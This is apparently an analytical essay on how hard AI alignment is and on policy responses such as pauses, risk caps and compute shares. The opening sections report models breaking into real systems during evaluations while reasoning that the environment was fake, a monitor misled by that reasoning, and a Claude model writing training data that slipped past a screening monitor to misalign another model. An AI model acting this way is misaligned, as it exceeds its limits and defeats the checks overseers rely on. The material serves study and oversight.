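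Anthropic first thought the break-ins were close to an honest mistake. In July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which attributed them mainly to operational failures because the models had kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. Its investigators then edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and restarted the model from various points in the record. Clearer signs that the internet was real barely changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that were shown the same outputs without the task were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now attributes the break-ins to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

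On Martin's scale, this looks like a fairly low level of difficulty. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task. But the biased reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which shows that a model can defeat a check that relies on its own account of events even if it doesn't intend to deceive. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's written reasoning, and about half when Anthropic removed that reasoning.

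Newer models behaved better in a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Biased reasoning had also declined in the newer models before Anthropic began tracking it closely, so the company can't have produced that improvement by training on the measurement. When researchers gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 more exercises in respecting limits, its average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale where 1 is best. The released version scored 4.1. These results are what we would hope to see if ordinary engineering could fix the problem. But the simulation has a weakness, because the newer models did harm only when they had concluded, correctly, that the situation was fake.

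The incidents are more worrying as evidence about timing. One of the break-ins happened in January, but Anthropic only discovered it in August, while assembling records for METR. There was also a hint before Mythos 5 came out. Anthropic had trained one version with early exercises in respecting limits and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. A government waiting for a trigger would have had to act on a difference that Anthropic's own researchers could not distinguish from chance.

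### Whether inspectors will be able to see more

The inspections that level 6 requires depend on research like that of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work inside, but Lindsey reports that it now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors supported by tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team doesn't think these tools are reliable enough to be the main defence.

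One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In the invented example, better tools for examining models' internals would raise the 20% chance that auditors catch a concealing model, and less readable reasoning would lower it. It isn't clear which effect will be stronger. The retreat from full understanding is a problem if alignment is at level 8, because developers would then need a theory of how models generalise.

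Developers also screen the data they train models on. To test such screening, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, told a Claude model to write data that would pass a monitor and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the monitor, and it eventually succeeded. The test was deliberately one-sided, so it doesn't measure how often harmful data gets through by accident. But it means a clean screening result, like a clean audit, is weaker evidence than it seems.

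Experiments like this one can also replace the invented numbers with measured ones. Researchers can plant a fault in a model and count how often auditors find it. They call these flawed models "model organisms", a term from biology, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Hubinger calling them "a testing ground for iteration". If auditors found 90% of planted faults, a clean audit would be much stronger evidence. But the figure would cover only the kinds of fault that researchers know how to plant, which may not include those that a much more capable model would develop.

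Governments also need someone outside the company to check its evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication, although it redacted nothing. METR has much better access in its separate investigation of the four break-ins. It can read records from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information.

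### How researchers read the same evidence

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wants to align a system that can take over alignment research, and some recent work suggests that this may be achievable. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems work on ten known failures, including deception and flattery, and the systems' best methods reduced these failures significantly. Anthropic cautions that such tests only approximate real misalignment, and that the researchers didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

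Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, called most present models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) but said he was very worried about later ones. He thinks that if developers only had to train away faults that are easy to detect, the problem would be no harder than building the steam engine. He and Leike therefore disagree less about the evidence so far than their reputations as pessimist and optimist suggest. They disagree about how much success with detectable faults will help developers once the faults are harder to see.

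Owain Evans, who studies how models generalise, takes a position between them. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with him, he finds today's alignment impressive but nowhere near reliable enough for artificial general intelligence. He gives the example of asking Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates to users who mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, but not to those who mentioned Google or OpenAI. A user who saw only one answer could not notice the bias.

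The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, which gave both sides something new to argue about. Yudkowsky had called solving it a dangerous threshold. In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) accepts that the proof means powerful AI is close, but thinks the order of events is lucky, because AI has become superhuman at research before it can act with broad autonomy in the world. He adds that the sudden jump Soares predicted, in which abilities outrun alignment, didn't happen. This is only weak evidence against the hard world, because Soares's argument doesn't specify how capable AI must be before the jump comes.

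Halberstadt (2026), in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, draws a different lesson from the proof. He doubts that current methods will work on a superintelligence that has improved itself, and he strongly favours a slowdown. But he argues that because an AI aligned with those methods solved a problem that people had failed to solve for generations, a successor might also solve the theory of alignment, if developers can keep it trustworthy that long. This view is close to Leike's. Halberstadt also warns that companies unable to align a model properly will continue, using superficial fixes that appear to work until the model encounters an unfamiliar situation. If he is right, improving test scores will become less reliable evidence of alignment as commercial pressure grows.

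Researchers do not know how long they have to resolve these disagreements. In *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises a warning from Pachocki, who expects AI to be improving itself within a few years and thinks nobody is prepared. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic looks admirable to people who think its methods can solve the problem, and badly inadequate to people who think the problem is well beyond those methods. The two groups also interpret evidence differently, so a falling rate of misbehaviour reassures the first and makes the second suspect that the tests have stopped working.

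### Estimates of catastrophe

People often use estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe as a stand-in for the difficulty of alignment. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Some respondents were instead asked about the chance of this happening because people couldn't control AI. Their median was 10%, even though loss of control is only one possible cause. Both medians in the 2022 forecasting tournament described earlier were lower. Kokotajlo's estimate of 15% is higher, even though it assumes that governments adopt his plan.

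None of these figures measures difficulty, because each also depends on what a person expects companies and governments to do. A forecaster who expects a strict international treaty can give a low number and still think alignment is extremely hard.

Even two people who expect the same policy and give the same probability of catastrophe can have opposite reasons for that number, and a survey that asked only about catastrophe would not show the difference. Using the losses in the decision table, someone who is certain that the world is intermediate should put the risk of catastrophe under self-governance at 20%, and so should someone who gives the easy world a 76% chance and the hard world 24%. But the first person should choose regulation, with a loss of 9 against 11 for a pause, while the second should choose a pause, with a loss of 14.8 against 17 for regulation.

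### Observations that should change minds

A warning sign is useful to a government if it is much more likely at one level of alignment difficulty than at others and appears while there is still time to respond. Isolated misbehaviour in a test usually fails the first condition, because some will occur however easy or hard alignment is. A better sign is what happens after developers repair a fault. If alignment is easy, the fault should stay repaired, and behaviour should also improve on tests that nobody trained for. If alignment is hard, scores may improve while the fault survives in forms that only a new method can detect. The decline in biased reasoning fits the first pattern, and Sonnet 4.5's score of 0% fits the second.

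If a model did unimportant work well for a long time, earned real responsibility and then deliberately abused it, Narayanan and Kapoor should reconsider their view that organisations catch misalignment early. The break-ins of 2026 don't quite fit this description, because they happened during testing, before anyone had decided to trust the models.

Staged rules depend on warnings remaining visible. If companies keep discovering serious incidents months afterwards, or if models' reasoning becomes unreadable before tools for inspecting their internals can replace it, the case for waiting gets weaker even if nothing terrible has happened. A law could tighten the rules when warnings become harder to see, without waiting for someone to catch a real model scheming. Outside auditors would regularly plant faults in test models, and stricter rules would take effect if a company's monitors caught less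 than a set share of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares should become less confident that alignment is hard if developers applied today's methods, unchanged, to several generations of much stronger models, and inspectors who reliably found planted faults found no others. They could reply that the decisive step is still to come. But if the break-ins are evidence that alignment is hard, their absence must be at least weak evidence that it isn't, because an observation can raise a probability only if failing to make it would have lowered it.

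Bostrom's case for a late pause depends on AI speeding up safety research, and Chen and colleagues found early evidence that it can. The case for an earlier pause would be stronger if further training undid the fixes made by AI systems doing this research, or if those systems secretly sabotaged the work. Developers can test for both with their current models.

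## How much safety a delay buys, and what users give up

Every argument for delaying AI, now or later, relies on a guess about how much a month of safety research lowers the risk from later models. Nobody has measured this quantity, called safety productivity, though it is one of the most important numbers in the debate. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out what a government could still promise without knowing it.

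The government in this model promises a risk cap and a deadline. The risk cap limits the hazard, which is the chance per month of catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Under the deadline, each level of capability arrives no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The deadline covers every level because a rival could overtake the leading company at any of them.

### Inputs that nobody has measured

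The main numbers come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example". At full speed, companies take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats the best human experts at almost all mental work, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over in that time. A well-run system of risk caps would lower that chance to about 40%. The 12-month deadline is the project's estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. These are all judgements, so Gan's results are consequences of those assumptions, not estimates of the real danger.

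In the model, a company's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the company uses 45% of that power to serve customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. Better models speed up research, so progress is slow at first and very fast at the end. The company covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months, when three quarters of the danger occurs.

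Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model by the same proportion. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start, with computing power held constant, would produce the fall from 75% to 40%. This implies that a month of research at the usual 5% share of computing power removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The results below express other productivities as fractions of this "fitted" productivity. If the company moves all its computing power into safety research, 20 times the usual share, it learns only 2.7 times as fast.

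The model also includes two sources of danger. Operating hazard builds up every month that an AI of a given strength exists, because the AI has repeated chances to act against its developers. Advancing hazard comes from training a stronger AI with unknown properties, and it depends on how far the company advances, not on how fast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operating an AI adds 0.01 of hazard a month and moving to the next one adds 0.03. A company that moves after three months accumulates 0.06, and one that moves after six months accumulates 0.09. A total hazard of H means a 1 − e<sup>−H</sup> chance of catastrophe, so the slower company faces a risk of 8.6% instead of 5.8%. Going slowly makes people safer only if what researchers learn in the extra time reduces the hazard by more than the delay adds.

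### When no rule can keep both promises

Without any safety research, the strongest model in the scenario would have an operating hazard of 2.82 a month, so catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average. (A hazard can be greater than 1 because it is a rate.) The cap is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. To meet it, research has to reduce the hazard by a factor of about 57, which takes 5.84 halvings.

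If a company puts all its computing power into safety research at the fitted productivity, each halving takes 2.94 months. The learning requires 5.84 halvings, so it takes at least 5.84 × 2.94 = 17.2 months, which is within the deadline of 18 + 12 = 30 months. If research is half as productive, the learning takes at least 34.4 months and misses the deadline. The company can meet the deadline only if productivity is at least 17.2/30 = 0.57 times the fitted value.

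Below 0.57, no rule can meet both guarantees. Rearranging the work or pausing at a better time can't help, because no schedule produces the knowledge faster. Even 0.57 is optimistic, since it leaves no computing power for developing the stronger model.

A government that can't rule out half the fitted productivity must therefore relax one of its promises, either by allowing a delay of at least 16.4 months or by raising the cap by at least two thirds, to 0.082 a month. If productivity might be close to zero, it can't promise any cap below the final model's unprotected hazard. This applies at level 10 on Martin's scale, where nothing would align AI, and at level 8 while the necessary theory is still missing.

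### Learning first and then repeating the original schedule

Gan also describes a policy that does keep both promises if productivity is high enough. For up to a year, the company puts all its computing power into safety research and develops nothing stronger. It then follows its original development schedule, a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so capability research that would have needed 50% of the total needs only 12.5%, and the company can put the rest into safety research.

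This version works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. That threshold is above the theoretical minimum mainly because the company must also offset advancing hazard, which takes one more halving. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody has found a rule that works or shown that none exists.

The company can also learn for a shorter time, or give customers some of the spare computing power during the second phase.

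| Version | Lowest productivity at which it works | Two-year services lost | Five-year services lost | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of learning, then all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 100% | 13% | 8% at 0.69; 2% at 1 |
| The cheapest version for a productivity of at least 1 | 1 | 52% | 4.1% | 8% at 1 |
| A year of learning, then the usual 5% to safety | 1.08 | 51% | 4.7% | 9% at 1, where it breaks the cap |

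In the version where users give up the least, the company learns for 7.5 months and then gives 21% of its computing power to capability research, 40% to safety research and 39% to customers.

All three depend on early lessons still applying to later models. If half of those lessons stop applying as models advance over the period, the most cautious version needs a productivity of 1.07 instead of 0.69, so it fails at the fitted value. Anthropic has found that alignment training sometimes carries over to new situations and often doesn't, which is directly relevant to whether a government should rely on this policy.

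### Lost services as a cost of over-response

The five-year losses look small mainly because AI services grow so quickly in the model that the later years make up most of the total. At full speed, five years of services are worth 13.65 times as much as two years. Under the most cautious version, customers receive nothing for 30 months. A company with no revenue for that long might not survive to provide the later services, and many businesses and hospitals would have to manage without tools they already use. The measure also treats services as an index of quality and computing power, so it doesn't separately count patients who die waiting for a treatment.

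A government has to accept these losses before it knows whether they were necessary. Suppose it plans for a productivity of 0.69 and the true value is 1. Customers then lose 13% of five years of AI services, when a loss of 4.1% would have met the cap. The extra loss still lowers the risk of catastrophe from 8% to 2%. That is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a catastrophe is at least one and a half times as bad as losing all five years of services, and nearly everyone does.

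If AI was less dangerous to begin with, a delay adds less safety for what users give up. Gan reran the scenario with lower risks from full-speed development and tightened the cap to match. The last two columns below follow from the paper's formulas.

| Risk at full speed | Matching cap (per month) | Risk under the cheapest version | Minimum productivity if the cap stays at 0.0492 |
|---|---|---|---|
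| 75% | 0.0492 | 8% | 0.57 |
| 25% | 0.0102 | 1.7% | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.0037 | 0.6% | 0.21 |
| 5% | 0.0018 | 0.3% | 0.11 |

With the matching cap, the minimum productivity is 0.57 and customers lose 4.1% of five-year services in every row. But each percentage point of lost services lowers the risk by about 16 points in the top row and only about one point in the bottom row. A government that thinks the risk is 5% could reasonably prefer a looser cap. If it keeps the cap at 0.0492, it can promise to meet both limits with much weaker evidence about safety research (last column).

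### Two ways to meet the same cap

A company can obey the cap and still be very dangerous. In one of the paper's simulations, the company develops at full speed until it reaches the cap, at about month 13, and then slows down just enough to stay there. It meets the cap and the deadline at the fitted productivity, yet the risk of catastrophe is 64.5%, against 2% to 8% for companies that learn first, because a hazard of nearly 5% a month adds up over the following year and a half. Meeting both the cap and the deadline guarantees only that the risk is no higher than about 77%. A limit on the total hazard over the whole period would protect people more directly.

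This result challenges the AI Futures Project's reasons for preferring a risk cap to fixed shares of computing power. The project objects that fixed shares add most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. It would rather slow down late, when haste is more dangerous and smarter AIs can help with alignment. Gan compared these policies and a pause devoted to safety research, giving each the same 12 months of delay. The table shows how many percentage points each adds to or subtracts from the initial 75% risk of catastrophe.

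| How safety research works | Fixed shares | Pause with safety research | Cap, slowing only when necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the main scenario | −58.6 | −54.8 | −10.5 |
| Half as productive | −34.7 | −35.0 | +20.8 |
| A quarter as productive | −15.3 | −20.8 | +24.5 |
| Three times as productive by the end | −63.2 | −55.3 | −65.0 |
| Half of early knowledge fades | −47.2 | −41.9 | +1.9 |

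The project's preference is slightly better if stronger models make safety research much more productive. If research is weak, slowing down late is harmful because the company spends extra months operating dangerous models and learns little from them. Fixed shares lower the risk in every row, which is a good reason to choose them when nobody knows which row applies.

The table is also a rough check on the earlier decision table, in which a pause lowered the hard-world risk from 80% to 35%. Here a one-year pause lowers the risk from 75% to 40% if safety research is half as productive as the fitted value, and to 54% if it is a quarter as productive. The decision table's estimate of how much a one-year pause would help in a hard world was therefore fairly optimistic.

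### When to pause

The value of pausing for a month depends on three things: the proportion of later hazard that a month of research removes (m), the hazard still ahead (A), and the operating hazard of the current model (w). One more month lowers total hazard by about

m × A − w.

At the start of the 18 months, with the usual 5% of computing power in safety research, this is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117. Waiting adds little risk because the current model isn't very dangerous yet, and nearly all the danger that new knowledge could prevent is still to come. By month 16, the current model is dangerous and little of the hazard is still ahead, so pausing raises the risk.

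Gan then finds the best time to start a 12-month pause in which the company moves its capability research into safety.

| Productivity by the end of the period | Early knowledge that lasts | Best start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | At once | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | At once | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
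| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge fades. Tripling research productivity isn't enough by itself, because lessons learned early protect people for longer.

Advocates of a late pause usually stress that better AI will help with safety research. In this model, they also need to show that what researchers learn from today's systems will soon be out of date. Even then, starting the pause immediately loses only about 3 of a possible 48 points. A government unsure of the best moment should therefore lean towards an earlier start, because waiting past about month 16 may make things worse.

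The case for waiting is stronger if progress is slower. When the full-speed period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best time to start the pause in the bottom row moves to month 26, and waiting until then gains about 6 points. A cap can also force the company to pause later. Under the bottom row's assumptions and a cap of 0.15 a month, about three times as loose as the original, the company can keep both promises only if it starts the pause between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it pauses earlier, too much of what it learns has faded by the time it builds the final models.

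"At once" here means as soon as AI can fully automate coding, which is when the model starts. The model supports pausing near the beginning of the most dangerous period, which is also roughly when the AI Futures Project wants strong pacing to begin. It does not test whether companies should stop earlier, as Yudkowsky and Soares want.

Gan and Bostrom reach different conclusions partly because Bostrom assumes that a finished system is harmless until launch, which is doubtful. If the assumption were true, w would be close to zero and a company could safely study its most capable model for as long as it liked. Better containment would reduce operating hazard and strengthen the case for a late pause.

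The model can also overstate the benefit of an early pause. In the model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost 5 points even if safety research achieves nothing, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company then passes through the dangerous levels more quickly. This assumes that a fast advance is no more dangerous than a slow one. People who worry about an overhang believe a fast advance is more dangerous, and if they are right, the faster advance after the pause could raise the risk.

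### Choosing how to divide computing power without knowing what works

A government may have to set the shares of computing power before anyone knows how safety research works. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers 13 possibilities, including that research is weaker, that early knowledge fades, that safety research also makes models more capable, and that the danger continues after the period ends. The government picks one fixed division that limits delay to 12 months and customers' losses to 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. It chooses by minimax regret. Regret is the added risk, in percentage points, compared with the best division within those limits for a given possibility, and the government picks the division whose largest regret across the 13 is smallest.

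If customers can use all the computing power that capability research eventually frees, the chosen division gives 50% to capability research, 14.5% to safety research and 35.5% to customers. In the ten cases where safety research doesn't also advance capability, no better-informed choice of fixed shares would have lowered the risk further. If customers can't use the freed power, the chosen division is different, and a better-informed choice would have lowered the risk in those ten cases by at most 0.15 points.

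The largest regret, 5.9 points, comes from a case in which safety research advances capability. Customers then get better models sooner and lose less than the government expected, so it could have chosen more safety research. Knowing in advance whether safety research would advance capability would cut the largest regret to zero, while knowing whether safety research is weak wouldn't reduce it.

This is compatible with the conclusion that everything depends on safety productivity, because here the government has already decided how much customers may lose. The best way to divide that amount is similar whether safety research is strong or weak. The government still needs to know the productivity to decide whether two months of services is the right amount to give up, or to promise that the risk will stay below a cap.

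Low regret also doesn't mean low risk. If research is a quarter as productive as the fitted value, the chosen division leaves a 96.8% risk of catastrophe, against 97.9% at full speed. The regret is zero only because no other affordable division does any better. (These risks exceed 75% because weaker research leaves people less protected at full speed too.)

When the government knows how safety research works, it can reduce risk further by varying safety's share of computing power over time. At the fitted productivity, a constant 14.8% share lowers the risk from 75% at full speed to 57.7%. For the same loss of services, a company that starts with more than a third of its computing power in safety and gradually returns to 5% lowers the risk to 51%. The same approach lowers a full-speed risk of 25% to about 14%, and one of 5% to 2.6%. All the computing power for the extra research comes from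 customer services, so capabilities aren't delayed and rivals gain no time. Companies could start with a policy like this even if governments can't agree on a pause.

### Whether customers or capability research should pay

The extra computing power for safety could also come from capability research. Customers would then keep their present services but wait longer for better ones, and for the computing power that becomes available once capability research is finished. In the main scenario, Gan finds that the extra computing power should come from customers alone if they could use more than 63.5% of all computing power once capability research is finished, and from both customers and capability research otherwise.

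The answer changes if capability research already takes more than about 64% of computing power, because trimming such a large share causes little delay. Anthropic's stock-market filing implies that at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and other internal work, so capability research's share could still be below 64%. If it is higher, a regulator should expand safety research by slowing capability research, and people who use AI today would lose very little.

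### Where the models are weakest

In the main scenarios, danger ends when AI surpasses the best human experts. Many people expect the worst danger to begin at that point, though the assumption would make sense if such an AI were still under control and could help to align its successors. If the final model's operating hazard instead continues and falls only as researchers learn more, the division chosen by minimax regret leaves a 99% risk of catastrophe. Continuing danger also strengthens the case for slowing down late, because what researchers learn near the end can still protect people for a long time. When Gan rescales the danger so that the total risk at full speed is still 75%, continuing danger raises the benefit of a cap from 10.5 points to 52.3.

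The models also assume that companies obey and that regulators can observe what they need to. A regulator can detect large amounts of computing power, but nobody can measure a hazard of 0.0492 a month. Researchers often can't say whether a project is about safety or capability, and companies don't yet keep the necessary records. Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research computing went to safety, based on best-effort labels from a single week. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor their models and accept independent audits. Gan points out that the accord sets aside no computing power for safety research.

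Finally, the rival is represented only by the 12 months it would need to catch up. If the original cap stays in place, the minimum productivity rises from 0.57 to 0.66 when the rival needs only eight months, to 0.78 when it needs four, and to 0.95 when the leader has no lead at all. A real rival could shorten the time by spending more or by stealing a model, and it might slow down if it saw the leader slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several competing laboratories instead of using a fixed catch-up time. It divides the obstacles to restraint into impatience, danger that falls on others, and the contest itself.

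## Whether restraint hands the lead to less careful developers

A pause lowers the total risk from AI only if it reduces the risk from developers who stop by more than it increases the risk from those who continue. The models in the previous section couldn't be used to check this because they included the rival only as a deadline. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds the rival as a second source of catastrophe. The rival starts six months behind the leader, never slows down, and builds up safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed. The other inputs are the same illustrative ones as before.

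| What the leading country does | Catastrophe from the leader's AI | Catastrophe from the follower's AI | Total | Total if the follower's danger outlasts the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 67% | 13% | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research into safety | 19% | 10% | 29% | 94% |
| Fixes compute shares (5% capability, 25% safety) | 11% | 31% | 41% | 86% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 51% | 36% | 87% | 97% |
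| Caps the monthly risk | 49% | 47% | 97% | 99% |

The risk cap fails the test because it removes 18 points of risk at the leader but adds 34 at the follower. A regulator who looked only at domestic companies would miss this, because the same cap lowers the risk from 75% to 65% when the model has no rival. The cap and the older-models rule both slow the leader late, when AI is most dangerous, and the follower can then catch up at that stage. Fixed shares spread the delay out and pass the test easily.

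The assumption behind the last column affects the risk more than the choice of policy does. The first total assumes that once either country has AI that beats the best human experts, it has some way to end the danger from the other country's AI. If it doesn't, a year's pause by the leader lowers the risk by only five points, far less than the 45 points that the earlier decision table gave a pause in the hard world. The risk then depends mainly on what the follower knows about safety. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk after the leader's pause would be 47% instead of 94%. A country that pauses alone therefore has a strong reason to publish its safety research.

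### Companies, countries and open models

When one company stops work, its competitors at home can take its customers, which is why the American companies keep asking for common rules. A national law can stop domestic competitors from doing this, but the work can still move to companies abroad.

The risk that AI development will shift abroad is mainly an argument against a pause, and a much weaker one against ordinary regulation. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts America's computing power at roughly ten times China's and estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. It adds that most people who want a pause want a mutual one.

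The last route is through openly released models. A pause can't recall them, and the strongest ones now come from Chinese companies. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers already build products on them. But a pause might slow the next generation of open models. *America First* argues that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, borrowed from American models, so slowing American companies would probably slow open models elsewhere too. If so, this route is only as dangerous as the one through rival countries.

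### The original racing model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman first formalized this worry in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses how many precautions to take, but precautions slow it down, and the fastest team wins.

The case of two teams that know each other's abilities shows how the model works. Let Δ be the better team's lead, on a scale where taking every precaution instead of none sets a team back by 1. Each team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If the leader's precautions give a chance s of a safe outcome, the follower can overtake by lowering its own chance to just under s − Δ. That is worthwhile for the follower if

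s − Δ > (1 − e) × s, or s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore be no safer than Δ/e without losing, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between the sides. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity (e = 1), the chance of a safe outcome is 20%. If each side minds the other's victory less, so that e is 0.4, the chance rises to 50%.

A lead gives a developer room to be careful. Anthropic reasons similarly when it says that democracies should secure a commanding lead by 2028 to avoid a neck-and-neck race. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's abilities. The second finding weakens the case for companies publishing their progress to build trust.

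Later models changed the assumptions behind that result. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), whom Gan cites, examined how the danger depends on what countries know about each other and on how decisive winning would be. Gan models the race month by month, so that safety knowledge accumulates, the follower learns from the leader, and the two can make an agreement and check it. A country is still tempted to rush when it knows a rival is close, but it may be able to stop if it knows the rival has stopped.

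### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It measured this on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on more than 50 benchmarks. The comparison predates Kimi K3.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington policy group SCSP, uses the same index but measures the gap in points instead of months. It puts the gap at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. A later comparison scores Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, and its benchmark results, taken at face value, suggest that it had caught up. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01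 disputes that reading.

By December 2026 the gap between American and Chinese models looked wide again. Earlier that year, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had put it at about 3%, the smallest on record. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and came 12th. But Artificial Analysis had revised its tests in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more questions that it keeps private. Under the old tests, the same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world.

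Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. If the revised index is a fair guide, Chinese models do best on established public tests and worse on long, unfamiliar tasks. Long tasks matter more for displacement because automated AI research consists of them, so I expect public benchmarks to understate the lead most relevant to displacement.

None of these figures shows how the gap would change once American companies stopped, which is the question a government would face before pausing. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) makes this point. The best-known answer comes from the AI Futures Project, which judges the present lead to be four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt. The 12-month deadline in the previous section came from that estimate.

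### Why catching up could take longer than the lead

The follower needs a year to catch up, which is longer than the lead, because it has less to learn from the leader as it gets closer. Suppose, with invented units, that the follower is six months behind and advances 4.9 units a month, 1 from its own research and 3.9 from learning from the leader. The gap is 6 × 4.9 = 29.4 units. If the leader stops, the follower closes 4.9 units a month at first, but the amount it gains from the leader shrinks in proportion to the gap, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

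If u is the ratio of borrowed to home-grown progress when the leader stops, Gan shows that

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

If the American lead is four to eight months and China would need 12 months to catch up after a halt, that implies China gets between 58% and 94% of its progress from the American frontier. Nobody has measured that share. If it were 41% and China still kept pace, a six-month lead would last less than eight months after a halt. It would last six months if China borrowed nothing.

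Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. His argument requires a large share of Chinese progress to come from American progress. The evidence for that comes from distillation, theft and access to chips.

### Distillation and theft

Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, is a standard technique, but American companies forbid competitors to use their models this way. According to SCSP, Anthropic says four Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes 28.8 million of these to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its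 traffic to it within a day.

These allegations come from a competitor that also lobbies for tighter controls, and they concern how hard Chinese companies tried to copy Claude, not how much they gained. SCSP cautions that benchmark scores can't separate the effects of copying from those of Chinese engineering. That engineering is plainly good. *America First* credits Chinese laboratories with several techniques that American ones now use, and the Chinese laboratories work with far less hardware. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power last year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI.

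Better evidence comes from what happened when American companies made distillation harder. Zhipu, or Z.AI, missed its November date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of those safeguards, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). We would expect such a delay if distillation mattered a lot. But the company released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month, and says a new design lets it match models about three to four times its size. One delayed model isn't enough to determine whether the borrowed share is nearer 58% or 94%.

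Theft could erase the lead. The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from being able to keep a determined government out of their systems, so if they race to build superhuman AI, China might steal it soon afterwards. If companies slowed down and spent the time on security, their real lead could grow. This argument is persuasive only if a pause leads to better security, because a paused company still has a model worth stealing.

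### The chip rule of 19 November 2026

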